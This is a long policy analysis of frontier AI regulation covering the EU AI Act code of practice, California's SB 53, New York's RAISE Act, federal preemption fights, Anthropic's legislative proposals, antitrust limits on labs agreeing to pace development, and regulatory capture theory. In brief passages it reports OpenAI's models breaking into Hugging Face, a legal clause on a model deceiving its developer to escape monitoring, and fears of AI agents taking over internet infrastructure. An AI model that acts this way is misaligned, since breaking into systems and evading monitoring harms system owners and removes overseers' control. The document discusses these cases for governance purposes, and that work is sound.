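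With a code of practice, the legislature imposes a short, general duty, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, and the code describes in detail one way of meeting it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can point to the code when the regulator asks for evidence. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the duty.

A customer can also make a developer's framework binding by contract. If a health ministry's contract requires the developer to follow the version of the framework in force at signing, the ministry can cancel or claim damages when the developer weakens it. This needs no legislation, but only the customer can enforce the term, and a ministry that has come to rely on the model may not want to.

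Consumer-protection agencies can treat a broken public promise as deception. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises, putting the company under a formal order without a fine. It took another seven years for Facebook to agree to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The commission is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under its consumer-protection powers. The drawback of this kind of enforcement is that companies can most easily comply by promising less, because it punishes them for promising more than they do.

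### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, and heavier ones on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the code of practice supplies it.

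The AI Office recruited independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting. Nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups took part between September 2024 and July 2025, when the Commission published the final text. The text has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

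A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework covering at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It defines risk levels in advance and states which it would not accept. Before a release it tests the model, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and it releases the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable under its own definitions. It sends its reasoning to the AI Office in a model report. After an incident, the company's first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

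OpenAI and Google disagreed over whether a safety framework should cover manipulation, but both signed the code, so both must now assess manipulation for the European market. Under the code, each company still decides how much risk is too much. The regulator also receives far more information than the public, since companies need to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risk.

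Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters of the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any chapter, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signers. Refusing does not exempt a company from the Act, but signing may reduce a fine, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

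### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and take a model off the European market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

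The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers and saw the requests first-hand. The office expected companies to have signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters, and it asked extra questions about models with systemic risk. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

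*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, about one for each company that has to answer. A unit that size can read paperwork, but it will struggle to test several new models a month. Britain's institute has three times as many technical staff but no power to issue fines.

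The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which it may need to learn of incidents. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that Europe had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively.

### California and New York

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, was vetoed in September 2024. SB 53, which passed a year later, requires less of developers. New York legislators passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would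 replace much of its text with that of SB 53.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
| The company publishes | Its safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
| The state receives | Incident reports, and regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Incident reports, and filings to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
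| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Both laws forbid companies from misleading the public about these matters, and California's also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's new office may be the more important addition, because it can write rules and publish annual reports, while California relies mainly on lawsuits by its attorney general.

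The revenue threshold protects small firms, which Lawfare notes Dario Amodei of Anthropic has repeatedly argued for. It also lets a start-up with billions from investors and almost no sales train a frontier model without being subject to most of these duties.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether a similar event would trigger a report in California depends on how a lawyer reads the deception clause. Reporting it would be a very small burden for a company, and a legislature that wants to learn from near misses should explicitly require companies to report them.

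The largest weakness is that the company writes the rules it must obey. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that also had another capability. The dispute was over the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework, but the company must publish and justify any significant change within 30 days.

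A $1 million fine is also only 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties. It would not deter a developer that expected to earn more than $1 million by releasing a model a day early, although a public lawsuit by a state attorney general might.

### The contest in Washington

The main federal dispute is over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The freeze included no federal rules to replace the state laws.

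Later proposals combined preemption of state AI laws with federal requirements for developers. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). It would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft. The bill would require outside evaluators who meet federal standards. It would override state laws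 on frontier AI but leave those on child safety and some other subjects in place.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so a company that ignored an order for a month could owe $7.5 million. On 29 September, the day six companies signed the Accord, opponents blocked a Senate bill for mandatory safety reviews.

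The best argument for preemption is that complying with fifty sets of rules costs more than complying with one. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute commentary on Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, calls such a patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating. The argument is persuasive for ordinary AI products, which states regulate in very different ways. It is much weaker for frontier safety, because New York copied California, and a company that reports every incident within the shorter deadline can satisfy both. A federal agency's one real advantage over any state would be access to classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers. That is a reason to add a federal law, and SB 53 already allows California to accept equivalent federal incident reports in place of state ones.

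### Amodei's principles, and the bill that came before them

Anthropic has taken two rather different positions on legislation. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress, and on 30 November Amodei published an essay proposing five principles for legislation. The table compares the two, using the accounts of the draft in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

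| | Draft bill, October 2026 | Essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the state may block a model | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | "Unacceptable risk to the public", before release or during training |
| Who decides | A federal court, which owes the Commerce Department no deference | The government, through a defined administrative process |
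| Who evaluates | Evaluators who register and certify themselves; developers may pay them | Government agencies or organisations they license, plus embedded evaluators |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Free to go further in most areas |

The draft drew heavy criticism. Hashim argued that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, partly because it required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of releasing it. He also praised its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

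Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft only translated the company's June proposals into legal language, and that newer ideas were not ready for a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced. Cimino's explanation accounts for the draft's omissions, but not for the obstacles it put in the government's way. The administration had recently forced Anthropic's models off the market, so the company understandably wants a judge to review such orders. Congress could provide for that by letting an agency's order take effect at once and sending it to a court within a few weeks.

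The first principle in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is that companies should complete a risk assessment whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and should disclose serious incidents. The next two are mandatory testing and outside evaluators with access like an employee's. The fourth is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has begun to follow its own 14-day version.

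The last principle would slow the whole industry. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei now prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power. Under these thresholds, an agency would block a model that reached a certain capability without matching safeguards. Parekh points out that this, combined with the testing rules, comes close to a licence to train.

It is also close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February because, it said, its rivals would carry on. That argument doesn't apply to a law, which stops the rivals too. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single defector can put the public at risk. The move from October to November is therefore in the right direction. But an essay isn't binding, and the text of Anthropic's next draft bill will be better evidence of what the company will support.

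### Where the others stand

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asked in 2025 for relief from state rules, and its June 2026 proposal for federal law still specified preemption in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the scheme would depend on. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, which called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, raised only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh notes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement.

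Google also asked for a federal override in 2025. But it signed the EU code in full, so it will accept detailed outside rules where the law already requires compliance. Meta refused to sign the code and then drafted the Accord, which is consistent with a preference for voluntary commitments over regulation.

The White House wants Congress to override state laws it considers burdensome, and President Trump has resisted new federal ones. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised a comprehensive bill. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects a veto, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside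 Anthropic. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the states will probably continue to write most of the binding American rules for frontier developers through 2027.

### Ball's private regulators

Dean Ball, who later helped draft the AI Action Plan at the White House, proposed an alternative to both self-regulation and a government regulator. He doubts that a central agency could adapt fast enough. He also objects to rules for particular models, because thresholds based on training computation missed early reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. He would regulate whole companies, including their research practices and the models they use only internally.

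Developers could opt in to any of several government-authorised private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse. The protection would not cover recklessness or deceit, and the government could withdraw the licence of a body that overlooked violations.

Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. Today the hospital could sue the developer for inadequate safeguards, though the outcome would be uncertain. Under Ball's scheme, a court would normally dismiss the suit, and the hospital could sue only the criminal, who is unlikely to pay.

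Ball wants the private bodies to compete so that better methods win, but they might compete to be lenient instead. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were officially recognised, competed with one another and charged the firms whose securities they rated. They gave top ratings to mortgage investments that soon collapsed. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted similar leniency from the self-certified auditors in Anthropic's draft, who would offer "the least bothersome audits available". Licences should make Ball's bodies more careful, but a regulator might hesitate to revoke one if that would also remove protection from every developer the body had certified.

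The harder objection concerns liability. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A standard written this year can't cover every danger of next year's models, and the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to deal with the dangers it leaves out. An opt-in scheme also does least to restrain reckless companies, because they can stay out.

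Ball would reply that the realistic alternative is a bad regulator. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he concedes that the public now relies mainly on faith in the companies, but he still opposes mandatory standards because he doubts that policymakers could design them. The EU code partly addresses this concern by leaving most technical choices to the companies and requiring them to justify those choices to an official. Amodei's second principle allows for licensed private testers, as Ball does, but makes the testing compulsory and drops the liability shield. This combination is better because it allows for several expert bodies without limiting victims' ability to sue.

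### Does voluntary practice help the law or hold it back?

There is a strong case that voluntary frameworks helped legislation in California. SB 1047 failed in 2024, when few developers had published a safety framework. By September 2025 all the leading American developers had one, so SB 53 could require a practice that was plainly feasible, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The EU code drew on the same practice. Embedded evaluators may move from voluntary practice to law faster, since Amodei proposed making them compulsory only a month after Anthropic let in its first.

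But the laws also copied the frameworks' main defect, letting each company set its own limits. New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models once California had a milder law to copy. When every company already follows a modest practice, it is easy for legislators to require only that.

The events of 29 September are weaker evidence of a promise displacing a law than they seem, because the Senate bill would probably have failed even without the Accord. The day before, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to do anything on AI before the elections beyond a weak measure on electricity costs.

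Europe legislated the duty first, then invited companies to help work out the details by a fixed date. Meta's refusal to sign did not release it from the duty. In Washington, companies have offered their practices without a legal duty, and refusing has few consequences for them. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) similarly argues, in discussing embedded evaluators, that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Voluntary practice is most useful to lawmakers when a law with a set date already backs it. Four months of enforcement are too few to show that the European approach makes models safer, but it has already obliged more than 30 companies to answer questions.

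Developers who say they are testing ideas for future laws could make the tests more useful by reporting what went wrong. Legislators drafting a rule on embedded evaluators need to know which access requests a company refused, how long it took to grant the others, and whether any finding changed a release. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish this information before the new Congress starts writing its bill.

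## Agreements among competitors and antitrust law

Until Congress passes a frontier AI law, a developer that wants its rivals to be equally careful has to persuade them or make an agreement with them. US antitrust law forbids some of those agreements even when the parties mean well. Rivals may usually share safety methods and write standards together, but if they agree to delay a product or limit what they sell, a court can treat them as a cartel.

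### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A company acting alone can't break this rule, so any developer may decide on its own to postpone a model's release for as long as it likes.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that the court won't consider any justification. The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a joint pause in AI development is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

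Safety may be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a society of engineers argued in the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a judge might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on third parties, but companies can't count on that.

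Judges also have reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a pact to share pollution-control technology as a way to delay installing it. The companies settled without admitting fault.

Customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lose $2 a month in value during a three-month joint delay, their losses total $60 million. The companies would owe $180 million, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one company. A large developer could afford that, so its lawyers would worry more about years of litigation, further suits by state attorneys general and, in a clear cartel case, prison for executives.

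### From sharing a flaw to slowing training

Courts have said very little about AI safety agreements, so this ranking relies on how they have treated other industries.

| What rivals do | Legal risk | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Share a software flaw or a jailbreak | Low | Adding prices, customer names or launch dates |
| Adopt a common test | Low to moderate | A test that newcomers can't afford or had no say in |
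| Agree on a release threshold | Moderate if each company may ignore it, high if they promise each other to obey it | Penalties for releasing anyway |
| Agree to slow training | Very high | Fixed dates, quotas and mutual inspection |

**Sharing a flaw.** Felstead (2026) writes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a 2015 cybersecurity law exempts exchanges of threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. The exemption probably covers much of what Frontier Model Forum members send each other, though a trick for getting a model to give advice on pathogens is not obviously a cybersecurity threat. The law is also temporary and lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, so companies should check that it is in force. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* quotes antitrust experts who thought even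 Anthropic's Project Glasswing risked violating the Sherman Act. That concern seems overstated, since the project helped companies repair their own software, but Anthropic did give several large rivals a head start over everyone else.

Industries often write shared standards, and courts usually accept them if the process is open. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code. A manufacturer of plastic conduit sued under antitrust law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court let its claim stand. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning should therefore give smaller developers a real vote, both to reduce antitrust risk and to be fair.

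Suppose four developers decide that a model needs a proven filter if the model raises novices' success at certain laboratory tasks by more than 20 percentage points. Their antitrust risk is fairly low if a standards body publishes that threshold and each company decides alone whether to follow it. The risk is higher if they promise each other not to sell a model without the filter, because they have then agreed to keep a product off the market. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own threshold, which is a weakness for safety but would help the companies in an antitrust case.

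Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers are told and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets defined safety thresholds. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause. It is larger if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that can trigger the pauses, because one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal pact among the companies carries the most legal risk. A plaintiff would use the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work as evidence of a conspiracy.

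OpenAI's charter contains an older promise of this kind, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and Felstead argues that the two might then have an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

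### What a government can offer

The quickest protection is a business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives similar advisory opinions. In 2020, during the pandemic, the department promised to answer urgent health requests within a week, so a fast answer is possible. But a letter doesn't bind judges, state attorneys general or customers, and the department can later change its position.

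The agencies can also publish general guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. On 23 February 2026 they opened an inquiry into possible new guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Guidance would reassure companies about the agencies' views, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

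A statutory exemption gives much stronger protection because it binds the courts. Congress has already given joint research a partial exemption. Courts must apply the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses from ventures that notify the government. The exemption could cover a shared programme for testing models, but the statute excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending the statute to allow a pause after a specific danger appears, with a time limit and outside review.

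A 2004 law also gives standard-setting some protection by treating standards organisations in a similar way. But the companies that take part are still exposed to antitrust liability, so an open process and a free choice about whether to adopt the standard matter more than the statute.

The Defense Production Act is another route that needs no new law. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives those that follow the approved plan a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The conditions include government supervision of the meetings and a finding by the attorney general that no agreement less restrictive of competition would work. It is uncertain whether an agreement to pace AI development would qualify, and only a willing administration could try it.

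A law or valid order that binds every developer avoids most of the antitrust problem. If it requires them all to stop at the same capability threshold, each can comply without an agreement with its rivals. Felstead calls congressional action the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Companies may lobby for such a law together, because courts generally protect joint requests to government. Informal encouragement from officials is not enough to protect an agreement between companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies that had propped up the price of gasoline.

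EU competition law also prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development, but it differs in letting companies, at least in principle, justify any restrictive agreement. They must prove that it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. Companies would find this difficult to prove for a general slowdown. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top enforcer regards competition itself as a protection against AI risk.

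### The pacing debate of 2026

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signers wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. A joint request to a government for tools carries little antitrust risk.

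On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. Amodei thought that an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

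The plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were legally difficult. He asked the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

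Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all publicly agreed the same day. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for them or an antitrust exemption before starting work. He was right about evaluators, since a company can admit them without its rivals' agreement, but that leaves open whether rivals may legally agree to limit the pace of AI development.

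The administration refused to grant an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, who by then chaired the president's science council, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for a waiver "so you can form a cartel". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks preferred to rely on product liability and market pressure. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown itself, saying that whoever wins with AI wins. The administration later dismissed the exemption as "moat-digging", a way to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

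Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". This is bad legal advice, because the Sherman Act forbids Anthropic and OpenAI from agreeing not to build a product, and a post by a presidential adviser would not protect them.

Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argued that the public exchange six days earlier was an unlawful agreement that would make their subscriptions worth less. They did not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even an exemption.

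The claim looks weak on the public facts. Agreeing that an idea is good is different from agreeing to carry it out, and Amodei had written that some of the coordination needed government support first. The plaintiffs would also have to show what they lost. But public statements by executives can cause legal trouble. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, after its chief executive proposed ending a price war on a call with investors. The plaintiffs' suit gives every developer's lawyers a reason to keep future discussions vague.

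### Is an exemption necessary?

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They would instead structure safety talks as a stopgap until there is "real leadership" in Washington.

There are good grounds for suspicion of an antitrust exemption. Most of the safety work companies want to do together is already lawful or close to it. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over an exemption suggests. An exemption would be dangerous because people who meet to discuss an unsafe model can easily start discussing when each company plans to launch. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, since they could use it to collude.

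Companies could reduce this danger without a new statute by structuring their safety talks. An independent chair could set a written agenda that excludes prices, customers and launch dates. A Justice Department lawyer could attend, smaller developers and outside researchers could take part, and the chair could publish minutes with the dangerous details removed. Each company would then decide independently what to do.

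The strongest objection to this arrangement is that it protects conversations but not a slowdown, because a company that decides alone still has to fear that the others will carry on. A joint slowdown would need either an exemption or a law that requires it. The companies have not been clear about what they want. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, whereas Law360 describes requests to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

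A law is the better choice, partly because voters can remove the people who would set the limit. A narrow exemption could still be useful in an emergency, for example to allow a 60-day hold after several companies find the same dangerous capability. Senators had secured a limited exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). That evidently did not settle the matter, since Amodei was still asking for a waiver in September.

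Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption but want clearer guidance, judging by the unnamed experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another objected that competition agencies lack the authority and expertise to decide how much competition to give up for safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't say how many people it asked, but the result is more persuasive because its members might have been expected to favour an exemption.

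### Who should set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the head of an AI company design the limits. When Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that the essay's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them once they become inconvenient. A speed limit does tend to help whoever is ahead, because the others have less chance to catch up. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who says the commission could enforce existing law against AI companies much more aggressively.

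The support of Altman and Musk, whose companies had no lead to protect, is a poor defence of Amodei's position, since all the members of a cartel can gain from it. A stronger defence is that the government had no plan of its own, and people who build these systems are well placed to notice when they become dangerous. Amodei also called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and by November he was proposing that an agency should be able to block models. Karpf's objection is much weaker against a proposal that gives the decision to a public body than against a private pact. Legislators can take the warning seriously and still write the limits themselves.

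### Slowing down alone

Since September the companies have mostly taken steps that require no agreement with each other, such as letting evaluators in. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which may relieve some of the pressure from investors. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

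These decisions are lawful because each company made them alone, but acting alone also limits their effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic would face legal risk if it asked its rivals to promise a matching delay.

The companies could at least find out which kinds of cooperation antitrust enforcers would allow. In April the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would still pursue unlawful collaborations, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. A senior American official has since said that enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. Two or three developers could respond by requesting a business review of one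 specific plan, such as a common test with a 30-day hold for any model that fails it. Even a refusal would be useful, because it would show Congress which kind of cooperation needs a law.

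## How companies can capture their regulators, and what limits it

When the administration called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", it was repeating an old accusation that businesses ask for rules to protect themselves from competitors. Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. People allege it much more often than they prove it, and in AI policy they use the term for two nearly opposite things.

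### Where the theory comes from

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler challenged the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Scholars have associated his article with the phrase "regulatory capture" ever since, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it.

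Stigler lists four favours an industry may want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and help fixing prices. Established firms usually prefer limits on new competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the country $5 billion a year or more. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery.

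Stigler's best evidence came from the weight limits that every state set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. He found looser limits where the average rail journey was longer, which is where trucks threatened the railways least. For four-wheel trucks, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average rail journey. Limits were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were better. Officials who cared only about road damage would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so the comparison suggests that the railways' interests were one influence among several. Texas and Louisiana provided more direct evidence. They let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

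In 2010, the law professor Wendy Wagner described another route, "information capture," which requires neither bribery nor persuasion. Tran and colleagues looked for it in comments on AI policy. A court may strike down a binding rule if the agency that wrote it ignored a serious objection, so officials can't safely skip a thousand-page technical submission, and no one faces a penalty for sending one. Groups with small staffs can't keep up and drop out, which leaves only the industry arguing with the agency.

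Tran and colleagues found little support for this in public comments alone, but Wagner's later work suggests looking earlier in the process. She, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Public-interest groups commented on only about half of them, and industry dominated the informal contacts before the agency published a draft.

### What an accuser has to show

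In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. They compare the usual evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father is murdered, which is reason enough to investigate the son but not to convict him.

Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. The letter proves only that an observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture, though generations of writers have quoted it as proof that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss are equally critical of economists. When large textile firms stopped opposing a rule on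 cotton dust, one economist presumed that they now valued it for keeping out new competitors. The rule might equally have survived because American institutions make any rule hard to change, or because the public liked it.

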